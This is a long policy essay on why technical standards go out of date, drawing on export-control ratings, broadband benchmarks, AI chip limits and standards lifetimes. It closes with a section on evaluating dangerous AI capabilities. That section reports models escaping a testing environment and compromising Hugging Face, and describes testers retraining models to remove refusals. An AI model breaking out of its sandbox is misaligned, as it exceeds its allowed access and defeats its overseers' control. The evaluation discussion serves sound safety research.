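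New attacks are hard to avoid because even a very large testing effort misses most of the flaws in a complicated product. Anderson gives the example of a program with a million flaws, each taking a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker who tests for 10,000 hours finds about ten flaws, while a defender who tests for 100 million hours finds about 100,000, a tenth of the total. The defender has roughly a one in ten billion chance of having found all ten of the attacker's flaws. In practice, many flaws have a common cause, so defenders can sometimes remove thousands at once, but a product that has passed a few months of testing will usually still have flaws for attackers to find.

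Anderson therefore prefers reviewers who gain from finding faults. NASA paid contractors a bonus for each fault they found in software for crewed spaceflight. Google employs a team to look for flaws in its suppliers' and competitors' products, and publishes the flaws after 90 days to pressure the makers, who fix over 97% of them. This kind of testing continues after a product goes on sale, and the maker does not choose the tester.

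Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the NSA, studied this history in 2025 for a Microsoft project on testing AI. In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, he calls security standards enforced by testing "at best a partial success" and expects their failures to be instructive for AI. Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* reports that experts from all eight fields in the project warned that early choices about how to test are hard to scale down or undo later. Baker described such choices as carrying the "DNA" of their historical moment.

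The Orange Book based its higher classes on shared military computers, and the US government took years to accept that few other customers wanted those classes. Europe's decision to let vendors choose and pay their testers has lasted even longer. The US government abandoned detailed evaluations of operating systems only some thirty years after it published the Orange Book. If AI testing follows the same pattern, the first rules on who selects and pays the evaluators may be harder to change than the tests.

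## Numbers written into rules: supercomputer exports and broadband speeds

A security certificate depends on the testers' judgement. Officials can avoid much of this judgement by writing a number into a rule. Some numbers last, such as W3C's contrast ratio for ordinary web text, which has stayed the same since 2008 because human eyesight does not change. But a limit on the speed of a computer or internet connection, or on the computing power used to train an AI model, can fail in three ways. Technology can advance until the number is too low, the measure can stop reflecting what matters, and companies can design products that fall just short of the limit. Raising the number helps when it has become too low, but not when the rule measures the wrong thing.

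### How to rate a supercomputer

Supercomputers can help engineers design aircraft, submarines and nuclear weapons. In 1984 the United States and Japan, the two main producers, agreed to coordinate their sales to other countries. US officials later adopted a measure called composite theoretical performance (CTP) to decide which machines needed an export licence. They expressed it in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994), a Commerce Department rule, sets out the calculation:

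1. Work out how many operations each processor could perform in a second, based on how long it takes to add or multiply.
2. Reduce this rate for short numbers. An operation on 64-bit numbers counts in full, and one on 32-bit numbers counts as two-thirds.
3. Combine the rates of all the processors into one figure.

An exporter could calculate the rating from a machine's design without running a program, but the rating might have little to do with how fast the machine did useful work.

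Gordon Bell criticised the proposed measure in *If you like pointless exercises* (1991). Bell warned that powerful workstations were already close to the range officials wanted to control, and that buyers could get the same computing power by combining smaller machines that were each below the limit. He suggested using tests that computer makers already ran, and asked for a measure that would change over time. As chief scientist of a computer company, Bell had an interest in looser rules, but both warnings proved correct.

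### Five increases in under three years

The Commerce Department set the first limit at 195 MTOPS in 1992, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress. The first two limits in the table defined a supercomputer. The later ones show when a civilian buyer in one of about 50 countries, including China and Russia, needed a licence:

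| Date | Limit in MTOPS | Ordinary computers around that time |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | About 6 for a PC with an Intel 386 chip |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | – |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | – |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 1,710 for a new Pentium III chip |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 2,282 for a new AMD Athlon chip |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 3,000 to 4,000 for the fastest mass-market chip |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | About 6,100 for the next generation of chips |
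| March 2002 | 190,000 | 6,000 to 12,000 for new desktops in 2004 |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years. No single desktop computer came close to the civilian limit, but desktops did pass a lower one, set by a law of November 1997. The law required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling any machine above 2,000 MTOPS to these countries, and gave several departments ten days to object. The Government Accountability Office's *Export Controls* (1999) rates one AMD chip on sale that October at 2,130 MTOPS and one from Motorola at 2,469. From November 1997 to August 1999 the government approved exports of 4,092 computers to these countries, of which only 141 needed a licence.

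President Clinton announced in July 1999 that the notification level would rise to 6,500 MTOPS, but the law imposed a six-month wait. The industry expected to have a single chip rated at 6,100 MTOPS by the autumn of 2000.

Officials forgot to update some of the numbers. In 2006 one anti-terrorism control still began at 6 MTOPS, the level of the Intel 386, a chip from 1985. New desktops were already at least 1,000 times faster in 2004. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) also admits that officials had "repeatedly overlooked" a 500 MTOPS figure elsewhere in the regulations when they raised the main limits.

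### Danger or availability

By the late 1990s the limits no longer marked the speed at which a computer became dangerous. The President's 1999 report to Congress concluded that no such speed existed, because computers of every speed had important military uses. McLoughlin and Fergusson repeat the example of the F-22 fighter, which engineers designed on a supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS, less than half the rating of the Motorola chip.

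Officials instead used computer makers' forecasts to set the limit above the performance of machines too common to control. They chose 28,000 MTOPS in August 2000 because the industry expected to be selling 26,000 MTOPS machines widely by early 2001. They chose 190,000 MTOPS to allow sales of servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips, which were also expected to become common. The second forecast was wrong, which shows that a limit based on forecasts can be too high as well as too low. The GAO surveyed ten companies and found only one with such a server, according to IT World Canada.

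GAO repeatedly criticised the government's reasoning. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that the study behind the 1996 increase lacked evidence that exports of the newly decontrolled computers could not be controlled. In 1999 GAO criticised the President's report for not defining its key terms. In 2000 it counted 172 military applications that people had run on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, while the President's report covered 22. In *Export Controls* (2002), GAO asked for a more thorough analysis of the increase to 190,000 MTOPS.

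### Clusters of cheap machines

GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) went further and called the whole system ineffective. Researchers had learned to build clusters, in which many ordinary computers share one large calculation. The Commerce Department's advisers had reported clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS in May 1999, fifteen months before the department set its limit at 28,000. If ratings added up, 41 of the Pentium III chips in the table would reach 70,000 MTOPS, and a buyer in China would not have needed a licence for any of them.

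Clusters were an imperfect substitute. Officials at Los Alamos, one of the US nuclear weapons laboratories, told the GAO that a cluster was harder to operate than to build, because without the manufacturer's software its owners had to schedule programs and move data by hand. Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998) concluded in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* that controls on hardware were still viable, though much weaker than before. The limits may have slowed some buyers, but they could not prevent access to this level of computing.

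The measure was also inaccurate for single machines. The rating depended mainly on a chip's clock speed and ignored how quickly the chip could fetch data from memory. Experts who met in December 1997 found that real performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two. Later, chip makers added multimedia instructions that process short numbers quickly, which inflated the ratings of cheap chips.

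In 1995 a study for the Commerce and Defense departments called MTOPS a poor basis for export controls, but the government used it for another eleven years. In January 2001 President Clinton favoured ending the controls, but kept them because the 1997 law required them. That law also referred to composite theoretical performance by name. There was also no obvious replacement. The GAO described three alternatives that Commerce's advisers had examined, but none of them dealt with clusters. The measure's defenders argued that an imperfect number was better than none.

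The replacement came in April 2006, after the 40 countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls on military technology, had agreed on it. Adjusted peak performance (APP) counts only calculations on numbers of at least 64 bits, which scientific simulations need. The formula is:

APP = 0.9 × *V* + 0.3 × *N*

*V* is the peak speed of a machine's vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers, and *N* is the peak speed of its other processors. Both are in trillions of calculations per second. The new limit was 0.75, so a machine built from ordinary chips could reach a speed of 2.5 before it needed an export licence, but a vector machine could reach only about 0.83.

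The new formula did not stop anyone from building a cluster. The Bureau of Industry and Security set the limit at 0.75 partly because Chinese clusters had already reached that level. It concentrated on special-order machines that were harder to copy, which was sensible because those were the only machines it could still hope to control. The limit still became outdated, and the Wassenaar countries agreed to raise it again in December 2015, according to Visual Compliance's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation*.

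### What counts as broadband

The US definition of broadband has had fewer problems with its measure and more with the timing of updates. In the Telecommunications Act of 1996, Congress described an advanced service by what people could do with it: send and receive "high-quality voice, data, graphics, and video" using any technology. This performance-based wording is still in force. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the industry, needed a number to count how many people had such a service, and has raised it three times:

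| Date | Download and upload speed | Speeds in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 200 kbit/s each way | Dial-up modems reached at most 56 kbit/s |
| 2010 | 4 and 1 Mbit/s | Roughly what a typical broadband subscriber received |
| January 2015 | 25 and 3 Mbit/s | 17% of Americans could not get this speed |
| March 2024 | 100 and 20 Mbit/s | About 7% could not get this speed; 42% of households had it in 2022 |

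The 42% comes from the National Digital Inclusion Alliance, a campaign group, and shows that many households that could have had the faster service did not buy it. The benchmark was well ahead of most home connections in 1999 but far behind them by 2010. The 2015 figure also lost most of its usefulness within a few years. By the end of 2019 about 96% of the population could get 25/3 service, so the benchmark did little to show where networks needed improvement.

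### Nine years at 25/3

The law requires the FCC to examine every year whether companies are extending advanced service to all Americans quickly enough. But it does not explicitly require the FCC to set a speed, as GAO's *Broadband Speed* (2023) points out. The FCC could comply each year by measuring access against the old speed and declaring that speed still adequate, much as NIST kept reaffirming DES.

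The FCC also missed some years. It opened no inquiry between August 2012 and August 2014, or in 2021 and 2022, and it never published a report on the inquiry it opened in 2016. It considered future needs in 2015, when it raised the benchmark, but not in the next five reports, even though members of the public had brought them up.

In July 2022 the FCC's chairwoman, Jessica Rosenworcel, sent the other commissioners a draft that proposed a broadband benchmark of 100/20 Mbps. The FCC then had four members instead of five, which may explain why the formal inquiry did not open until November 2023. The FCC's *2024 Section 706 Report* (2024) adopted the new speed in March 2024, with two of the five commissioners dissenting, and called the change "long-overdue". The FCC's reasons included Congress's refusal in 2021 to fund new networks slower than 100/20 and the growth of remote work and remote medical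 appointments, according to Inside Global Tech's *FCC Raises Speed Benchmark for Fixed Broadband Services* (2024).

The FCC also had an incentive to wait. When it raises the benchmark speed, more people are immediately counted as lacking adequate service, and the law requires the FCC to act immediately if it finds that progress is too slow. The GAO does not make this argument, and the incentive cannot fully explain the wait, because the FCC did raise the speed twice after 2010.

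The delay also affected public spending. In January 2020 the FCC set up a fund to support rural areas without 25/3 service. A village with 30 Mbit/s would not have qualified, although that was well below the speed Congress required less than two years later.

### The position in 2026

In August 2026 the FCC reversed its 2024 finding and concluded that companies were deploying broadband quickly enough. It did so without lowering its benchmark. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Pleased With Pace of Broadband Deployments* (2026) reports that 96.9% of people could get 100/20 Mbps service in June 2025, up from 94.5% two years earlier. The larger change was in how the FCC read the law. In 2024 it had asked whether everyone had access, but its *Nineteenth Section 706 Report Notice of Inquiry* (2025) proposed asking whether access was growing at a reasonable pace, which can lead to the opposite conclusion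 under the same benchmark.

The FCC also abolished a long-term goal of 1,000/500 Mbit/s, which it had adopted in 2024 without setting a date for meeting it. It had argued that nobody could predict what people would need, and that the goal was unfair to satellite and fixed wireless services, which could not reach such speeds. The unfairness argument is weak, because the test under the Act is what a service lets people do, and not every technology has to pass. But without a date, the goal gave companies little to plan around, unlike NIST's announced retirement dates for old ciphers.

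*Comments to the FCC Regarding Its Inquiry on Deployment of Advanced Telecommunications* (2025), from the technology policy institute ITIF, argues for defining broadband by users' experience instead of "arbitrary numbers". The Act already comes close to this, and the FCC would still have to decide how to measure that experience. Mobile speeds vary from place to place, and the FCC has never set a single benchmark for them. It instead reports coverage at several speeds, from 5/1 to 35/3 Mbit/s. This gives more information than a single benchmark would, and the other figures remain useful when a low speed becomes irrelevant.

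### Chips designed to the limit

The US limits on AI chips are the clearest case of companies designing products to stay under a legal limit. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of chips that reached both of two limits. The first was a processing score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers being processed. The second was a data transfer rate of 600 gigabytes a second with other chips. Nvidia's A100 scored 4,992 and transferred 600 gigabytes a second. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing score but transferred only 400 gigabytes a second.

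The processing score also counts operations on short numbers, which officials had stopped counting in 2006 because including them exaggerated a machine's value for scientific work. AI models run mostly on short numbers, so the 2006 formula leaves out much of what makes an AI chip powerful.

In October 2023 the department dropped the data-exchange limit, which brought the A800 under control. It also added limits on processing power per square millimetre, so that buyers could not just use more small, efficient chips instead. Nvidia then designed the H20, with a score of 2,368, just under the 2,400 at which a lower tier of controls began. The 2023 limits did not cover memory speed, which matters for running large AI models, and the H20 had faster memory than the H100, a much more powerful chip that Nvidia could not sell to China. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia directly that the H20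 needed a licence, without first rewriting the formula, but that summer it agreed to allow sales again.

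## What the cases have in common and which design choices worked

The table compares twelve of the cases. "Shown inadequate" gives the year of the first public demonstration or official finding against the standard, and choosing that year sometimes took judgement.

| Standard | Published | Shown inadequate | Withdrawn or replaced | What kept it in use | Design features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
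| Orange Book | 1983 | 1989 | 1998 (last evaluation) | Government purchasing | Ratings for a single version of a product |
| DES | 1977 | 1998 | 2005 | Banks' equipment, and no successor until 2001 | Fixed key length, five-year review |
| GOSIP | 1988 | 1993 | 1995 | An order to buy OSI products | Named protocols, dated references, waivers |
| A5/2 | Late 1980s | 1999 | 2007 | Phone makers and operators waiting for each other | Negotiation that an attacker could alter |
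| Supercomputer rating (CTP) | 1992 | 1995 | 2006 | A law that named the measure | A number that officials kept raising |
| SSL 3.0 | 1996 | 2014 | 2015 | Browsers that retried with old versions | Version numbers, no extensions |
| WEP | 1997 | 2001 | 2004 | Chips built for one cipher | One cipher, no negotiation |
| HTML 4.01 | 1999 | 2004 | 2014 | W3C's work on an incompatible successor | Fixed edition |
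| WCAG 1.0 | 1999 | 2003 | 2008 | Nobody had the job of declaring its conditions met | Expiry by event, rules tied to HTML |
| NIST's password formula | 2004 | 2010 | 2017 | Auditors, and policies copied from it | Fixed scores for length and symbols |
| South Korea's rule on banking security programs | 2006 | 2011 | 2015 | Regulators who kept prescribing methods | Named methods |
| US broadband benchmark of 25/3 Mbit/s | 2015 | 2019 | 2024 | A yearly review that could leave it unchanged | A single number |

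The median gap between the evidence and the withdrawal is six years. Even after withdrawal, use often continued. Shops could keep using WEP until 2010, and most of the largest South Korean banks still require the security programs.

Somebody had usually published the problem, so ignorance explains little of the delay. More often, changes were delayed because the people who would have had to pay for them were not the people at risk. South Korea's software makers, for example, sold to banks, but the flaws in their software endangered the banks' customers. In *Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions*, a paper for the board that oversees the internet's architecture, Thaler (2017) finds that a change goes most smoothly when everyone who pays for it also gains from it. Otherwise someone has to make the change cheaper, for instance by giving away software, or make delay expensive.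 DARPA did both to get TCP/IP adopted.

### Versions and continuous revision

Versioning works best when old and new editions are compatible and people switch editions often enough to keep the switching mechanism working. WCAG's editions are compatible, so a website that meets the newest one also meets nearly everything in the 2008 edition that US law still cites.

A mechanism that people rarely use can fail when it is needed, as IP's version number did. Every packet starts with this number, but equipment could not reliably use it to tell IPv6 from the older IPv4. Thomson and Pauly (2021), in *Long-Term Viability of Protocol Extension Mechanisms*, explain that engineers instead gave IPv6 its own value in the Ethernet label around the packet. This worked because Ethernet equipment already handled many different values there. Email has had less trouble because every message depends on header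 lines, such as the recipient's address, and people add new kinds so often that mail programs have to cope with unfamiliar ones.

The work of running incompatible editions side by side can grow quickly as editions are added. Egyedi calculates in *The Impact of Competing Committee Standards* that translating each of *n* editions into every other one takes *n*(*n* − 1) converters. Five editions need 20 converters, and a sixth raises the number to 30. In practice, not every pair will need converters.

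Continuous revision suits HTML because the companies that control the specification also update the browsers. Smartcard laboratories use a more limited form, adding new attacks to a shared list while the certification criteria stay the same. But frequent revision cannot fix a bad measure. US officials raised the supercomputer limit five times in under three years, and buyers could still get around it by linking cheap machines together.

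### Stating the result and updating the method

A performance-based requirement lasts only if people can measure the result. NIST's 2004 limit on password guessing named no technology, and an agency could sensibly apply it today. But the formula for scoring passwords failed because it was a poor measure of how easily an attacker could guess one.

WCAG 2.0 has lasted well partly because W3C could update the techniques without changing the criteria. US broadband law similarly combines a lasting description of the service with a minimum speed that the FCC can change. This separation helps only if somebody updates the part that can change, and the FCC took nine years to replace its 25/3 Mbps standard.

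Broad wording also makes assessments somewhat less consistent, as the disagreements between WCAG evaluators showed. If a fine or a contract depends on the result, a cruder rule that every inspector applies the same way may be fairer.

### Reviews, expiry dates and expiry events

Review clauses have the weakest record of these design choices. NIST reaffirmed DES four times, though in 1999 it limited single DES to older systems. ISO still lists its standard for ALGOL 60, a programming language from 1960, as confirmed. In February 2004, the review list of ISO/IEC JTC 1 included a 1976 standard for the markings on printing-ribbon containers. The ALGOL 60 and printing-ribbon standards probably harm nobody, but they show how easily a standard can survive a review.

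The IETF never followed its own rule on reviewing lower-level standards. In 2004 two of its members tried making retirement the default, as *Getting Rid of the Cruft* (Lear and Alvestrand, 2006) reports. They listed about 125 old standards and assumed that each would be retired unless someone gave a reason to keep it. Almost any reason was enough. The first round left 61 standards to retire, and further review cut the list to a little over 40, several of them gateways to OSI systems. The work took one mailing list with 29 members and about 244 messages.

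This experiment is the best evidence that the default matters, although it dealt with easy cases. Most of the retired standards were for technologies that had died out or never caught on. The group left off its list a standard for using DES on the internet, because members wanted a separate document about the security risks.

The IETF dropped the review rule in 2011. *Reducing the Standards Track to Two Maturity Levels* (Housley, Crocker and Burger, 2011) reports that the lack of reviews had done no apparent harm to the standards process. This is plausible for voluntary standards, since engineers can ignore an old one. But users may still have been harmed, and a regulator may still need to review a standard that companies must obey.

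Sunset dates worked when a replacement was ready, people knew the date well in advance and somebody could enforce it. Web certificates meet all three conditions, because browsers reject an expired certificate and software can fetch a new one automatically. Thaler gives American analogue television, which ended on 12 June 2009, as an example of removal on a fixed date. Broadcasters could switch off their transmitters, so viewers with old sets had to get a converter or find another way to watch. The card industry postponed its first deadline for dropping old encryption, probably because shops had too little notice. An expiry date achieves little when renewal takes almost no effort, as with Internet-Drafts.

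Expiry by event suits changes whose timing nobody can predict, but someone has to decide when the event has happened. W3C never settled who would decide this for WCAG 1.0. For TLS 1.0 and 1.1, browser makers could measure how many connections still used the protocols and make the decision themselves. Thaler likewise suggests removing an old protocol once its use falls below a stated level. Relying on usage levels works less well if the remaining users include a hospital or a public information service, as Mozilla found in March 2020.

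### Working code and the removal of old options

Requiring implementations exposes designs that nobody can build or intends to use. The requirement is most effective before buyers depend on a standard. OSI's committees could have learned from working products which options to drop, but by 1990 the government was already ordering agencies to buy OSI products. It also matters who implements a standard. The WHATWG asks for the support of browser makers because they will decide whether a feature reaches the public. Two working prototypes from a university would be much weaker evidence that it will.

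Working code can show that two products communicate, but not that they are secure. The export ciphers worked perfectly well.

Because of downgrade attacks, a better option often does little to protect users until the old one is gone. Thaler adds that a long overlap gives the old protocol time to spread further. Running IPv4 and IPv6 together was supposed to ease the move to IPv6, but Egyedi notes that it also made the move less urgent.

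The alternative is a "flag day", on which everyone switches at once. In 2017, Thaler considered this impractical for the internet as a whole, but a limited version worked in 2019. Some of the servers that translate domain names into addresses could not handle a newer message format, so other machines would retry with the old one. Operators and software makers removed this workaround. Thomson and Pauly say the coordination took enormous effort, and a few servers became unreachable for most users. The change was possible because most machines already supported the newer format and relied on it.

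A coordinator can also help when each company fears losing customers by moving first. The Internet Society, a non-profit group, persuaded competing firms to turn on IPv6 together in 2012. In a one-day trial the year before, everyone could switch back afterwards, but some participants found no problems and left IPv6 on. The GSM Association also acted as a coordinator, but it struggled to retire A5/2 until it declared unencrypted calls preferable to it and backed tests for new phones.

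Removing outdated technology depends less on the text of a standard than on who controls the products that use it. Browser makers can reject an old cipher in their next update. ETSI banned the GEA-1 cipher in 2013, but phones still contained it years later because nobody was testing for it.

### Standards that lasted

The table contains only standards that ran into trouble, so it can't show how often a design choice leads to failure. Some long-lived standards have the same features. DES and AES both have five-year review clauses, for example, but AES also has longer keys. A fair comparison has to look at what the successful standards did differently:

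| Standard | First published | What it fixed | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethernet | 1980 | The layout of a frame, including 48-bit addresses | Cables, speeds and what the frame carries |
| IP (version 4) | 1981 | The packet header and 32-bit addresses | The networks below and the applications above |
| Unicode | 1991 | The number assigned to each character | Unassigned numbers, fonts and ways of storing text |
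| AES | 2001 | The steps of the cipher and 128-bit blocks | A choice of three key lengths, and how to link blocks together |

Ethernet began at 10 Mbit/s on a shared cable. Engineers have since raised its speed to at least 800 Gbit/s and largely abandoned the shared cable, but the frame, the format in which devices package data, is still recognisable. Any two devices that communicate must agree on the frame. The cable matters only to the equipment at either end, so a company can install faster cables in one building without asking anybody else to change.

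Unicode's designers learned the value of a fixed core from a mistake. In 1996 they moved thousands of Korean syllables to new numbers, so new software misread existing Korean text. They then promised never to move or remove a character again. They don't change characters' official names either, even to correct one that contains the misspelling "BRAKCET". The 1996 edition also expanded the number of available codes from about 65,000 to more than 1.1 million, which left plenty of room for new characters.

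IPv4's designers made the mistake of fixing the address length at 32 bits, which allows about 4.3 billion addresses, too few for today's internet. IPv4 has lasted partly because it was flexible about everything else and partly because it is very hard to replace, so a standard's long life is weak evidence that it was designed well.

Formal committees can produce lasting standards too. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *JTC 1 Business Plan 2025* (2026) cites a standard for radio tags, which shops and hospitals use to track items. The standard's first version grew out of a 2004 proposal, and companies now sell more than 20 billion compliant tags a year. JTC 1 chose a success to promote its own work, but the case shows that slow procedures do not always prevent wide adoption.

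These standards mostly specified what independent parties had to agree on and left the rest open to improvement. However, this pattern comes from a few famous standards that survived. A thorough test would also need to include forgotten standards with a similar design.

### Research on how long standards last

Economists have studied larger samples of standards. *The Dynamics of Standards* (Egyedi and Blind, 2008), a book on the tension between stability and change, collects much of the early work. In its chapter *Factors Influencing the Lifetime of Telecommunication and Information Technology Standards*, Blind (2008) found that standards have shorter lives where technology changes faster, and recommended adapting maintenance to each technology. *Determinants of survival ratio for de jure standards* (Tamura, 2018) reached a compatible result from about 14,000 Japanese standards, whose lifetimes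 varied with the field and the type of standard. Both studies give reason to doubt that one review interval can suit every standard.

*Essential Patents and Standard Dynamics*, by Baron, Blind and Pohlmann, has the most detailed results. It covers 3,551 computing and telecom standards published between 1988 and 2008 by bodies such as ISO, the ITU and the IEEE. It counts a new version of a standard as an upgrade, and the withdrawal of a standard with no direct successor as a replacement. By 2010 the bodies had withdrawn 1,709 of 4,671 versions but only 367 of the standards, about one in ten.

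The researchers then estimated what changed the rate of replacement, meaning the chance that a standard still in force would be replaced in a given year:

- A change in another standard that the text cited raised the rate by about 60%.
- The more later standards cited a text, the lower its rate. When a body did act, it was also more likely to upgrade such a text than to replace it.
- An upgrade lowered the rate for a while, but the effect wore off.
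- Inventions that had built up in the field since the last version raised the rate, mainly for older standards.
- A standard that included patented technology had a rate about 60% lower than one that did not.

The last result concerns essential patents, which any product that follows the standard must use. Companies may prefer to declare such patents on standards they expect to last, so the researchers also compared similar standards with and without them. The bodies replaced 21 of the standards that had essential patents, compared with about 42 predicted. Patent owners have a reason to pay for upgrades, which may keep a standard useful, but they can also resist a replacement that would end their royalties. Upgrades explained only a small part of the difference, so resistance or some other form of lock-in probably contributed.

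These studies measure how long a standard stays in a catalogue, which can differ greatly from how long it is useful. ALGOL 60 would count as a survivor by that measure. A standards body may also withdraw a standard because nobody needs it, even if no new technology has replaced it. The results are therefore better evidence of how committees behave than of when standards become inadequate.

### The case for stability

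Slow change has advantages as well as disadvantages. When Baltimore burned in 1904, fire crews came from as far away as New York, but few of their hoses fitted the city's hydrants. *Technology Standards and Standards Organizations* (Baron and Spulber, 2015) describes the fire and reports that an earlier investigation had collected more than 600 sizes and variations of hose coupling. A slightly outdated coupling on every hydrant would have been far more useful than the best design on a few.

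People also need to know that a standard will last before they spend money on it. Equipment and training built around one standard may be worth little under the next, so a buyer who expects another change soon has good reason to wait. Egyedi gives the example of Blu-ray and HD DVD, two competing high-definition video discs, when customers reportedly put off buying either. Baron and colleagues conclude that new technology can arrive too often as well as too rarely. The best interval depends on the cost of switching and on how much people lose each year by keeping the old technology.

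Changing one standard can also force changes to others, which may need new citations, tests and certificates. Baron and Spulber's database holds 629,438 standards documents with more than 3.5 million references between them, an average of more than five each. In *Between Supply and Demand*, Egyedi distinguishes changes that follow from innovation from those that arise in the standards work itself, and recommends better quality control for the second kind. Testing a draft properly can prevent some later corrections.

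A stable measure also makes results comparable over time. In 2019 about 96% of Americans could get what the FCC called broadband, and in 2023 only 94.5% could. The share fell because the 2023 figure uses a benchmark with four times the download speed, not because networks had got worse. An agency that changes a measure can keep results comparable by reporting the old and new figures together for a few years.

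Legal certainty is another reason to keep a fixed text. A company accused of breaking a rule needs to know what the rule required at the time, and a supplier cannot price a contract if its duties may change next month. Dated references and HTML's six-monthly snapshots provide this certainty, as long as somebody updates the citation.

A standard can keep some parts fixed and let others change. Thomson and Pauly recommend that designers publish a short list of properties that will never change, with examples of things that may. Companies can then invest in the fixed parts with some confidence. The other parts still need regular use to stay changeable.

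## Standards for evaluating dangerous AI capabilities as of late 2026

Ethernet and Unicode fixed a small core early and left the rest open. Dangerous-capability evaluations have no such core yet. Evaluators work from drafts, voluntary guides and broadly worded legal duties. What they measure also changes every few months, and some tests that looked hard in 2024 or 2025 can no longer show that a new model lacks a dangerous skill.

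### From a threat to a decision

An evaluation of whether a model could help an amateur produce a dangerous virus might go like this:

1. Specialists describe the threat scenario, including who might try and which steps would normally defeat them.
2. They choose tasks that stand in for those steps, such as questions about failed laboratory experiments, because nobody can safely test the real thing.
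3. Testers try to bring out the model's full ability, which they call elicitation. They may improve the prompts, give the model tools, let it try many times or retrain it so that it stops refusing.
4. People or another AI model grade the answers and produce a score.
5. The developer compares the score with a threshold, for example the average score of trained virologists.
6. Managers decide whether to release the model, add safeguards or test further.

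Elicitation choices, such as how many attempts a model gets, can greatly change its score. If a model has a chance *p* of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt therefore has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 30 attempts. Which figure matters depends on the threat. A hacker can often see at once whether an attack has worked and try again, but an amateur with 30 different laboratory protocols may not know which one to trust.

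Using the same procedure for every model can therefore treat some models unfairly, which is a problem for anyone writing a standard. Government bodies from nine countries and the European Union discuss this in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They advise testers to grade every model in the same way, but to vary the prompts when the aim is to find out what each model can do. They also want testers to record every change they make to the procedure and its effect on the results, so that others can tell whether a higher score came from a better model or from more effort by the tester.

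The final step, drawing a conclusion about risk from the evidence, can go wrong even when the tests are sound. In May 2026 METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed part of a risk report by the AI company Anthropic and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a survey about the model's use, and METR thought the sample size, the questions and their framing made the survey weak evidence about overall risk. In an earlier review of an Anthropic report on sabotage, METR had found the evidence generally clear. A standard that covered only how tests are run would not have caught the problem with the later report's reasoning.

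### Four kinds of test

Testers mostly use four methods:

| Method | What testers do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Put a fixed set of questions to the model and grade the answers automatically | Models may have seen the questions in training, or score too high for the test to be useful |
| Agent task | Give the model tools and a goal, such as breaking into a practice network | Results depend heavily on the tools, time and computing power allowed |
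| Expert red-teaming | Ask specialists to get dangerous help out of the model | Specialists are scarce, and another team may get different results |
| Uplift study | Compare what people achieve with and without the model | It takes months, and newer models may appear before the results do |

Written guidance is most detailed for benchmarks, which are cheap and easy to repeat but least resemble what an attacker would do. The International Network leaves red-teaming and uplift studies out of its guide and refers readers elsewhere for most advice on agents. It also warns that automatic grading can lead testers to measure whatever a machine can score instead of the ability they care about. Auditors similarly checked passwords for symbols because these were easy to see.

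Agent tasks can also be dangerous to run. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* mentions reports that OpenAI models escaped their testing environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. NIST's AI centre has since published practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation.

### NIST's three drafts

NIST has drafted separate documents for benchmarks, for assessments of AI systems in general and for uplift studies. All three are voluntary guidance.

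The benchmark draft, NIST AI 800-2, came out on 30 January 2026. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST asked for comments by 31 March and said it expected to write voluntary guidelines for other types of evaluation later. The draft groups nine practices under choosing a test, running it and reporting the results. It leaves the choice of benchmark to the evaluator and marks some practices as "emerging", so readers can see which advice is least settled. NIST says it will update its guidelines "as the field advances", which is weaker than a review clause because it sets no date.

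Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that the draft gives reliability too little attention. The researchers tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, running each task five times, and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. They want evaluators to report how much results vary between runs and how bad the worst failures are.

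This is good advice for a company deciding whether to trust a model with its accounts, which needs it to succeed every time, but a risk assessor should worry about whether the model can succeed even once. A model that succeeds 70% of the time has only a 17% chance of succeeding five times in a row, but a 99.8% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. The draft allows for this by noting that high-stakes risk assessments may look at a model's best or worst behaviour.

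The Princeton group also found that the answer key of a customer-service benchmark marked some correct answers as wrong, which had made models look overconfident. So a benchmark needs maintenance even if the models never change.

International agreement came quickly by the usual standards. The Network's members met in San Diego in December 2025, and NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) announced a list of agreed practices and open questions on 13 February. The fuller guide, published in July, builds on NIST AI 800-2 but still had to cite that document's January draft.

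NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduces a second draft, NIST AI 200-2, which was open for comment from 7 August to 6 October. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. An organisation follows four stages to design its own assessment, in which "events" and "tools" produce data about the qualities it wants to measure. The method is meant to work for any AI system, from a statistical model to an agent. It should go out of date slowly because it does not depend on a particular test, but two laboratories could follow it and produce results that cannot be compared.

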